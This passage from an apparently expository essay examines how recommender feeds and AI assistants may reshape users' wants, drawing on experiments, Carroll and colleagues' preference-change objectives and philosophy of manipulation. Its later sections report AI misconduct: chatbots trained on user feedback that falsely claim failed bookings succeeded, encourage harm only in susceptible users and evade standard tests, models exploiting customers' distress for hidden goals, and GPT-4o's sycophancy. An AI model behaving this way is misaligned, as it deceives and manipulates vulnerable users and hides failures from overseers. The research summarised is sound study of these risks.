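The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole hypothesis by assigning people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Liu and colleagues again found no substantial effect on attitudes. The real recommendations they had collected from YouTube became slightly more moderate after an extreme video. But YouTube had changed its system in 2019, and an earlier version may have behaved differently.

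These sessions were too short to show the effects of months of viewing. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Haroon and colleagues followed over 2,000 frequent YouTube users for longer. Nudging the recommendations got people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Habit and self-control

A feed might also change people by becoming a habit. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied this with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. They temporarily paid some participants to use social media less, and let some set limits on their own future screen time.

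People's use stayed below its old level after the payment stopped, which would not have happened if the money had only given them a reason to do something else for a while. So using social media now seems to make people use it more later, and a break seems to weaken the habit. This is field evidence that habit can change behaviour, although it concerns time spent on the apps rather than a taste for any particular content.

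People who could set limits on their social media use used it substantially less. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of self-control problems, because a person who is content with how much they scroll has no reason to limit their future use. They also found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their own lack of self-control. Real users therefore seem to be worse at foreseeing how a visit will go than the two-selves model assumes.

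Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the experiment and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Brookings' policy brief on the experiment, *Digital addiction*, rounds this to a third. Under the model, someone who spends 60 minutes a day on these apps would spend about 41 if they had perfect self-control.

The 31% comes from a model, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data. It is also an average across social media and doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from ranking. An endless chronological feed might also be hard to put down. A small experiment by Adrian Holzer and co-authors with 138 Facebook users suggests that the feed itself matters. When they reduced the newsfeed to a minimum, people spent 64% less time on the site. When users could manage the content of the reduced feed themselves, they spent 39% less.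 But removing most of a feed takes away useful posts as well as habit-forming ones.

The 31% is not the share of people's wants that platforms have created. Someone who scrolls for longer than they would like may have wanted the same things all along and failed to act on them, in which case the platform has mismeasured their wants without changing them. The persistent effect of the payments is better evidence that users changed, because past use altered later behaviour.

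### Why these experiments can miss large effects

An experiment that lasts weeks can find no effect even if years of use have had a large one. It can also overstate an effect by measuring a reaction that soon fades, as anger did in the study of hostile posts. Adjustment to a new ranking usually takes about three months, according to Stray and colleagues, so six months is long enough for most of it. But six months is short compared with the time many people have spent on social media.

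Randomising individuals also hides any effect that a feed has through other people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new ranking makes each user 1 point warmer towards the other party through the posts they see. If everybody had it, friends would also write friendlier posts and creators would stop producing outrage, which would add another 3 points, for a total of 4. An experiment that gives the new ranking to a few thousand people would find only the 1-point effect, because the friends and creators around them still have the old feed.

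Stray and colleagues expect the indirect effect to strengthen their results, since less polarised users share posts that are less polarising, and creators, journalists and politicians adapt to what a ranking promotes. But the indirect effect could also be zero, or work against the direct one. To measure it, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities that have little contact with each other.

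Only the platforms could easily run such a test. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that researchers can hardly monitor a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, and that owners rarely give it because the results might harm their reputation. The Decoder reports that Meta did cooperate with academics in 2020, but let them test only changes it had approved in advance.

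Independent researchers can choose what to test, but they have weaker tools. A browser extension can't change the feed in a phone app, where people do most of their scrolling. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. A platform can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

The control groups in most of these studies kept the platform's normal feed, so the experiments compare one influence with another. They can't show how people would have developed without any feed.

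### What this means for claims about wants

The experiments support the claim that ranking affects what people see and how long they stay. They also show that it can shift some opinions within weeks, and that its effects can continue after it is turned off if people made lasting choices, such as whom to follow, while it was on.

These studies weaken the popular claim that recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary users, and the hope that switching off the ranking would soon reverse polarisation. They don't show that feeds are harmless, because small average effects can hide large effects on a few vulnerable people, and most of the samples were too small to find such groups.

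The argument that long-horizon systems are rewarded for changing their users remains untested. These experiments changed which posts people saw but not the objective used to select them, and none compared a system trained for immediate clicks with one trained for retention.

Researchers probably favour studying political attitudes because standard survey questions about them already exist. Decades of thermometer ratings let researchers express an effect as the number of years polarisation took to rise by the same amount. No comparable record exists of how much people want, say, kitchen makeovers. Platforms do have detailed records of what people click on, but clicks depend on both what people like and what the platform shows them, as the YouTube-like experiments showed. A survey can ask what people want to see, but the answers may only reflect what they have got used to seeing.

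Gauthier and colleagues measured policy priorities, which are a kind of want because they concern what people would like the government to do. The accounts people follow are closer to the wants that a feed predicts, because following someone is a deliberate choice with lasting effects. But following a new account doesn't necessarily mean that a person's taste has changed. Someone may always have been inclined to like an activist they had never heard of. To tell the difference, researchers could show both groups the same unfamiliar accounts in random order after the experiment and see whether the people who had used the ranked feed chose differently.

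## Which of a person's changing wants should a system serve?

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The principle "serve the user" doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because refusing would override what Alice wants now, while ordering the food would withdraw the help she asked for in this kind of situation.

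It would help to know why Alice changed her mind. Her doctor may have told her that she can eat what she likes again, so the facts have changed but her aims haven't. She may be tired and hungry after a bad day. Or the assistant may have changed what she wants. Carroll and colleagues describe a version in which developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly content with her fast food, though the thought might have horrified her at the start. Her request could be worded identically in all three cases.

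### Eight candidate objectives

Each version of the user (each cognitive state θ) has its own reward function, so the designer has to choose which versions count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each based on a different choice.

In the table, R_θ(t) is the reward that the user in state θ would give to what happens at step *t*. The user's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θ_H at the end. π_noop is again the policy of doing nothing. The system maximises the expected value of each sum.

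| Objective | Formula | A case that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t) | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ_H(t) | Bob is converted even if the horizon is one step |
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀(t) | Charlie's chatbot encourages his unhealthy thinking |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under π_noop) × R_θ(t) | Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
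| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t), using only policies under which the user develops as under π_noop | Diana's fitness assistant can't nudge her |
| Myopic reward | R_θₜ(t) for the current step only | The feed shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_θ*(t) for one chosen version θ* | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version must expect at least as much reward as under π_noop | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

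Under real-time reward, the objective that led to Bob's conversion, people judge each moment as they live it. This objective can even lead a system to act against the wishes of every version of the user. In an example from the paper's appendix, the user gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for an intervention. An intervention puts the user in a state where those scores rise to 25 and 20, and leaving them alone returns them to normal. The user prefers to be left alone in both states. But over ten steps, leaving them alone yields a total of 50, while intervening at every step except the last yields 185.

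Final reward judges an experience by what the person wants at the end, because people often understand an experience better once it is over. But an objection stops counting as soon as the system has removed it. If Bob is converted, he gives 100 to the theory that converted him, and if he is left alone, he gives that outcome only 10, so converting him immediately raises the system's score.

Initial reward scores a system by the user's starting judgement, even if the user's views later change. This is meant to remove the system's reason to change people, since the changes can't affect its score. But it can also trap people in their starting views, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. For example, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot keeps encouraging them, although he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking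 him again later may not help, because he may only repeat what he said at first.

This objective can also lead to changes that nobody will enjoy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it, rating each step of his new life −10. The best policy, judged by his original ambition, is still to make him a poet and keep him one.

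Natural-shift reward uses the judgements the user would have formed without the system, so people can at least grow in their own way. But Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the policy that scores highest under this reward still pushes him into poetry.

Under constrained real-time reward, the designer rules out every policy that changes how the user develops. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also prevents Diana's fitness assistant from giving her a nudge she would later be glad of. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

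A myopic reward removes a system's incentive to influence users slowly but not its incentive to use clickbait, as the thumbnail example showed. A system's horizon can also be hard to identify, as with YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose each video by the predicted length of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a platform keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead.

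The privileged reward approach treats one version of the user as the one who knows best. Some philosophers have suggested using the person you would be if you were fully informed, impartial and calm. Nobody can reach that state, so a designer has to guess what such a person would want or choose a version that does exist. Choosing is also hard, because Diana may seem wiser when she is energised, yet she may be right when she is tired and thinks she needs a rest.

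### When versions of a user disagree

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every version of the user who could arise. Bob's situation is ambiguous because original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, and converted Bob always wants to see them. The user who gives higher scores after an intervention also changes, but that situation is not ambiguous because both versions of the user want to be left alone.

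The eighth objective avoids having to pick a winner. It accepts a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where EU_θ(π) is the total reward expected from π if version θ judged every step. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the rest.

This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, though it has no basis for choosing between them.

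For Bob, the same rule permits only inaction. Original Bob rates each conspiracy theory 110 lower than doing nothing, and no gain to converted Bob can make up for this. Doing nothing always passes, because the rule compares it with itself. Converted Bob gives −100 to every step of inaction, but this has no effect, because versions of the user can veto only actions. The more people a user could become, the more vetoes there are, so a general-purpose assistant that followed this rule strictly might do very little.

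The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means that Alice's food doesn't arrive, her earlier self can veto the assistant's order. But without an assistant she would presumably have ordered the food herself, and compared with that, placing the order may leave neither version of her worse off.

Bob's case and Diana's are mathematically identical, so any formula that uses only the model's contents must treat them alike. If Diana's assistant ought to nudge her and Bob's ought to leave him alone, no such formula can get both right. Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that the model should also include whatever makes the cases different, but doubt that designers could get all of that information from users in practice.

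### Wants about wants

Philosophers have suggested that other facts about a want might matter besides its strength, such as whether the person endorses it, how it arose, and when in their life they hold it. To test these ideas, suppose that over a year a video feed gives one user a taste for opera and another a taste for online gambling. Neither user had any interest at the start, but by the end both seek out their new pastime without prompting and say they are glad they discovered it.

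In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished what people want from what they want to want. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as gamble, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because it means wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. An actor preparing to play a gambler might want to feel the desire to gamble without wanting to act on it.

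Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* gives the example of someone who wants a chocolate chip cookie but wishes they didn't. On Frankfurt's view, people have free will if they are free to want what they want to want.

Frankfurt was explaining free will, but his distinction suggests that recommenders should serve the wants that people want to act on, much as the two-selves model counts only the reflective self's gains. This rule rightly implies that a feed should stop offering gambling to a gambler who hates it. It also explains why Alice's first request has a special claim, since it was about her later wants.

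The December gambler is a harder case because he is glad to be a gambler. His wants fit together as well as the opera lover's do, and the rule depends only on how they fit together now. If a feed changed both what he wants and what he wants to want, the result would still satisfy the rule.

People's wants about what they want can be shallow, too. Someone may wish they loved opera because their colleagues do, but enjoy musicals far more. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference of this kind shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

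### Wants that fit what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a good decision if people adjust their wants to what they can get. He calls this adjustment adaptive preference formation, and his example is the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If satisfying wants is the measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, because the fox doesn't want them. If people could adapt to anything, the measure would be useless for making decisions, since every option would satisfy them in the end.

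Elster contrasts the fox with a Buddhist, who gives up desires deliberately. The fox's want changes through a process it neither chose nor noticed.

By limiting what people see, recommenders can produce sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't easily get. If a feed dropped pop music until little but opera remained, a user's new taste for opera might be partly an adaptation to what was available. The platform could check by bringing the pop music back. If the user still chose opera, that would be stronger evidence that they wanted it.

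The gambler would probably pass this check as well. He came to want something because the feed kept showing it to him, not because he gave up on something he couldn't have, and that want may persist however many alternatives he is offered. Elster's account is therefore better for detecting wants that have shrunk to fit a narrow feed than wants that a feed has inflated. It also can't mean that every adapted want is suspect, because everyone's tastes depend partly on what was around when they formed.

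### Earlier and later selves

Carroll and colleagues describe two theories of rational choice that Parfit discussed. According to the present-aim theory, people should act on their present aims, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. According to the self-interest theory, they should do what will be best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want now.

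A user's present aims can change over the year in which a feed acts. If the feed follows the aims the user had in January, it never promotes gambling or opera. If it follows the user's aims at each moment, it serves whatever taste it has produced by then. Serving the user's long-run interest looks more promising, since gambling may leave the user in debt and opera probably won't. But the platform would then have to supply a view of what is good for people that doesn't come from their wants alone.

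Richard Pettigrew, in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise. A person facing a decision should take a weighted average of how their different selves would value the outcome. With only two selves, this is:

value = w × (value to the earlier self) + (1 − w) × (value to the later self)

Suppose the January user would rate a life with the new habit −5, the December user would rate it 8, and both would rate a life without it 0. With equal weights the average is 1.5, so the feed should create the habit. With a weight of 0.7 on the January user, the average is −1.1, so it shouldn't. The answer changes when the January user's weight exceeds 8/13, or about 0.62.

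These numbers could apply to opera or gambling, so the formula treats the two differently only if the later selves get different weights. One might give less weight to a self produced by someone else's manipulation, but that requires an account of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues add that people who reassess the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. They also doubt that the weights can be separated from the values, because Bob's feelings about becoming a happy believer are already part of what he wants.

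Pettigrew came closer to a workable test in later work on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that make people more likely to pick one option. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards, as judged by themselves. In 2022, Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and proposed that people should approve both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to a series of actions.

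This test can distinguish the two users. If asked in January, most people would probably say they don't want to become keen gamblers, while many would be happy to find that they like opera. But the test also lets the January user reject a future want out of ignorance. Someone who dismissed opera without ever hearing any could miss years of pleasure.

### What makes influence illegitimate?

One can judge the influence that produced a want instead of the want itself. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In their view, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because it is hidden, whereas a person facing an argument or a threat usually knows about it. People who don't notice an influence can't agree to it and may fail to resist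 it.

Ashton and Franklin don't think manipulation has to be hidden. Someone can know exactly how a slot machine keeps people playing and still be unable to leave. If Ashton and Franklin are right, a platform can't make its influence acceptable just by explaining it on a help page.

The definition also fits software awkwardly, because it requires intention. Perhaps nobody at the video company wanted anyone to gamble, and a model detected that gamblers watch more videos. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll and colleagues concentrate on cases like this, in which a system manipulates people without its designers intending it. They describe four elements that a definition might include, and find problems with each.

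A system has an incentive to change its user when doing so increases the reward it receives in training. To check for this incentive, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's actions, through the user's preferences, to its reward. But the system may never learn to act on the incentive. A language model can also manipulate users without one, by imitating manipulative text.

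In the 2023 paper, "intent" distinguishes influence that works like part of a plan from accidental influence. The term doesn't imply that the system is conscious, and it doesn't excuse the designers. One possible test is to change how users respond and see whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep influencing them. If the feed stopped promoting gambling clips once they no longer made people watch more, that would be some evidence of intent. Researchers don't agree on how to establish intent, partly because they often can't inspect a system's predictions about the effects of its actions.

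Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware may not measure this reliably, because they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. The system's designers may not know how it is trying to change people either.

On one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires estimating how the person would have developed otherwise, a difficulty that also arises with natural preference shifts. Influence can bypass deliberation without being harmful in this sense. Changing the default on organ donation forms greatly increases registrations, mostly because people don't bother to switch, and many consider this a good result. Others would say it still does some harm by bypassing people's judgement.

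The opera lover and the gambler may be alike on the first three elements. The same feed had the same incentive to keep both watching, it used the same methods, and neither user noticed. They differ only in harm. Anyone who thinks the feed wronged only the gambler must therefore rely on a judgement about gambling. The alternative is that the feed wronged both, and the opera lover was lucky in the result. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition doesn't mention harm, so it points towards this second answer if someone intended the influence.

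### Don't teachers and advertisers do the same?

Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers all change what people want, often on purpose and without asking first. If this is acceptable, critics of recommenders need to explain how a feed is different.

One reply is that a good teacher gives reasons that pupils can examine and disagree with. Franklin and colleagues cite Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. By this standard, a lot of advertising is manipulative, since a jingle gives no reason to buy the product. That isn't a strong objection to the standard, because advertising may be harmful even though it is common, and viewers can at least usually recognise an advert as an attempt to sell them something.

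Franklin and colleagues take another reply from the philosopher Ben Colburn, which is that hidden influence leaves people with wants they can't correctly explain. This suggests telling users how a want arose and seeing whether they keep it. The opera lover may not mind learning that the feed included some arias because similar users had enjoyed them. The gambler may feel differently about his hobby when he learns that the feed promoted it because gamblers rarely close the app. But a person can keep a want after hearing the explanation because it has become a habit, rather than because they approve of it.

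These replies work less well for education than they seem to. Small children can't assess a teacher's reasons, and adults often justify compulsory lessons by saying that the pupils will be grateful later, but converted Bob would be grateful too. Schools have other safeguards, because parents and inspectors can read a syllabus and object to it. A personalised feed usually lacks these safeguards, because it teaches each user something different that nobody else sees.

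### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because some users like the way a recommender changes them. They want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them. People also have preferences about how they change. Someone might be pleased to grow fond of opera by exploring it, but not to grow fond of it because a feed had hidden everything else.

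A recommender that could predict its effect on users could request their consent before changing them, much as film ratings warn people about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it inferred from a few clicks that a user loves 1970s musicals, the user could correct it, and it would treat those clicks as an anomaly.

Such answers supply information that the eight objectives lack. Diana might say she wants to become someone who exercises, and Bob that he never wants to believe conspiracy theories. A designer could then tell their cases apart. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that their model can't represent preferences like these directly, because its reward functions don't rate a change from one version of the user to another.

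Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant can change what people want for dinner without changing their wish to be healthy, although a serious illness might change both. Alice's assistant could have asked her at the start what to do if she changed her mind. She might have told it to wait a day and ask again, which would give a craving time to pass but still let her change her plans. Some people want arrangements like this. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants used limits on their own screen time when given the option.

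A day's delay wouldn't protect Alice from an assistant that had spent months soothing her worries. Slow change is a problem for consent in general. A system that asks for consent to each video separately would never have a change to report, because one aria won't give anyone a taste for opera. It would have to ask about the direction of the feed over months, but experiments with deployed feeds show that even the average effect of a change is hard to predict, let alone the effect on one person.

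The system can also change people's answers. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first influence people's meta-preferences and then change their ordinary preferences with their permission. They don't know how easy this would be. Holding people to their January answers would prevent it, but would lock them in as it did Charlie. Accepting their December answers lets people grow, but also lets the feed influence whether they approve of the changes it makes. The choice between initial and final reward therefore applies to meta-preferences too.

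Appealing to what people would want after calm, informed reflection doesn't settle which wants a system should serve. Franklin and colleagues point out that the belief that calm reflection reveals a person's true wants is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

A platform could at least find out how much it has shaped the answers. It could ask a random group of users in January how they would like their tastes to develop, give half of them a feed with no gambling videos, and ask everyone again in December. If many more people with the ordinary feed then said they were happy to gamble, the feed would have changed their meta-preferences as well as their habits. The platform would still have to decide which answers to respect, but it couldn't present the December ones as independent approval of what it had done.

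## What changes when the system is a conversational assistant?

Alice can tell her assistant why she now wants fast food, while a feed would have only her clicks as evidence. An assistant also writes its own content. A video service that has no video about a particular tap can at best recommend one about a similar tap, but an assistant can write instructions for that tap and adapt them to a nervous beginner. It can keep notes about the user from one conversation to the next. If it has access to a shop or a calendar, it can order a washer for the tap or book a plumber.

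The abilities that help an assistant find out what someone wants also make it easier to influence that person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that a model familiar with someone's values and weak points could pick the arguments and emotional appeals most likely to work on them. It also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people's preferences towards its own objectives while seeming to serve their wishes.

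### How ratings and memory affect an answer

Ratings affect an assistant during training. Developers start with a language model that has learned from a lot of text, and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind these signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. As with a feed, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

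Developers learn what users like partly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Most answers get no rating, so developers can train a second model to predict the ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about a chatbot in commercial use, found such models unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users often didn't rate a clarifying question but did rate the concrete answer that followed, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictions favoured flattery too. The developers used the predicted ratings only as an extra score for choosing among candidate answers.

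Memory, by contrast, doesn't change the model. The software saves a summary of the user, or whole conversations, and puts some of this text before the user's next question, so the model responds to both. A thumbs-up from one person can slightly change everyone's answers, while a stored note affects only the answers given to the user it describes.

A model trained on users' ratings, along with information about each user, can learn which kinds of people approve of which kinds of answers.

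### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a chatbot on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones.

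| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it and leave out the risks |
| Booking a trip | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user more often tries it |
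| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had rarely behaved in these ways, except sometimes in the advice setting, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward this behaviour, which made it likely to appear. In the advice setting, for example, users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

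They therefore ran the therapy setting again with most of the simulated users rewarding sound advice and only a few rewarding encouragement. Before each conversation, the chatbot was given a description suggesting that the user was either independent or gullible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to the rest. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

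An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10% approve of encouragement. Among the susceptible 2%, those rates are 20% and 90%.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80.2% |

Encouraging every user would lower ratings sharply, so training would never produce that behaviour. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises average approval by 1.4 percentage points, which looks like a modest product improvement. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find about two harmful ones.

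Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model. Mixing in ordinary safety training made some models score better on these tests but didn't make them much less harmful. The researchers also used another model to remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped inventing bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

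All of this happened with horizons of only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot didn't need to plan far ahead to benefit from influencing people. Training with horizons of up to ten exchanges was unstable and didn't make the behaviour much worse. The experiment is two years old, and it used small models and no real people. However, the researchers found similar behaviour in several other models, the largest about three times the size of the first.

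### What later studies found about ratings

If people generally prefer flattery, any model trained on their judgements should learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three large collections of human judgements by checking whether the answer people preferred agreed with the user more than the alternative did. In two collections, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, which was designed to capture diverse values across five countries, the margin was only 1.5 points.

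Much of this preference concerned true claims, where agreeing is correct. When users made unjustified moral claims, visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the judges in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

The same researchers also trained a small model with another language model as the judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that would probably lead a judge to reward sycophancy, and had a language model write the scoring rules for each. For each value, they trained one version of the model to show it and another to show its opposite. The versions trained to show the values agreed with users inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. The difference is consistent across the values, but small given that the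 researchers chose values likely to encourage sycophancy.

These studies weaken the idea that human feedback inevitably produces models that flatter. They bear less on the 2% result, because preferences in a large collection can favour good answers on average even if a small minority rewards harmful ones. Models can also target vulnerable people without being trained on such feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden business goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money worries to promote it. GPT-6.1-sol hardly pursued the goal, so this behaviour isn't inevitable either.

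### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it was too agreeable. The company had updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem, and staff changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

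In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second account on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

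OpenAI's assessment was early, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It wrote that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. Because the new training signal also came from thumbs ratings, this trial was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much.

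Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good numbers instead. Afterwards it promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI also said in the first account that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But a longer horizon also gives the system more time to benefit from changing what satisfies people, as it does for recommenders trained for retention.

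### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to study memory. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal dilemmas, with and without information from these conversations, and used another model to judge whether the advice was too agreeable or flattering.

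A memory profile, a short summary of the user, increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy didn't change significantly with a profile, but it rose by 25% when the model received the real conversations and by 15% when it received invented ones that had nothing to do with the user. Any long exchange may therefore produce part of the effect. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with the profile or the real conversations.

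Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only if the model could infer them. In those cases, the ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale.

Agreeing more with someone you know can be reasonable, because you may understand their situation better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from fictional users and varied the information placed before each message.

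| Information before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| Long conversation with a user, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Long technical conversation only | −1.5 |

All 14 models agreed more with a user when they had that user's profile. A different person's profile made little difference, so the increase doesn't come from profiles in general. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, so an assistant can have a lot of information about its user without becoming much more sycophantic.

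The size of the effect in everyday use is harder to estimate, because the researchers designed the messages to elicit agreement and real memories are often sparse or out of date. The researchers suggest that assistants leave out the profile when a question calls for factual correction. This would be a sensible default for checking a tax rule, but not for medical advice, where an accurate answer may depend on the person's history.

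### Handing over judgement

An assistant can also make decisions that users might have made themselves, such as whether to leave a partner or what to write to that partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations rather than reading them themselves.

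The researchers looked for three patterns. An assistant might distort people's picture of reality, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It might judge for them what is right or wrong, or whether a partner is "toxic". Or it might take over their actions, for example by writing every message in a courtship and telling them how long to wait before sending each one. They measured the potential for harm because a single conversation rarely reveals whether someone acted against their own values.

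Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

Users had usually asked for this help. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or what to say next, and they accepted the answer with little objection. In a small number of conversations, people later regretted sending a message the assistant had written because it didn't sound like them. Asking for a draft isn't a problem in itself, and the study doesn't count every kind of deference as harmful.

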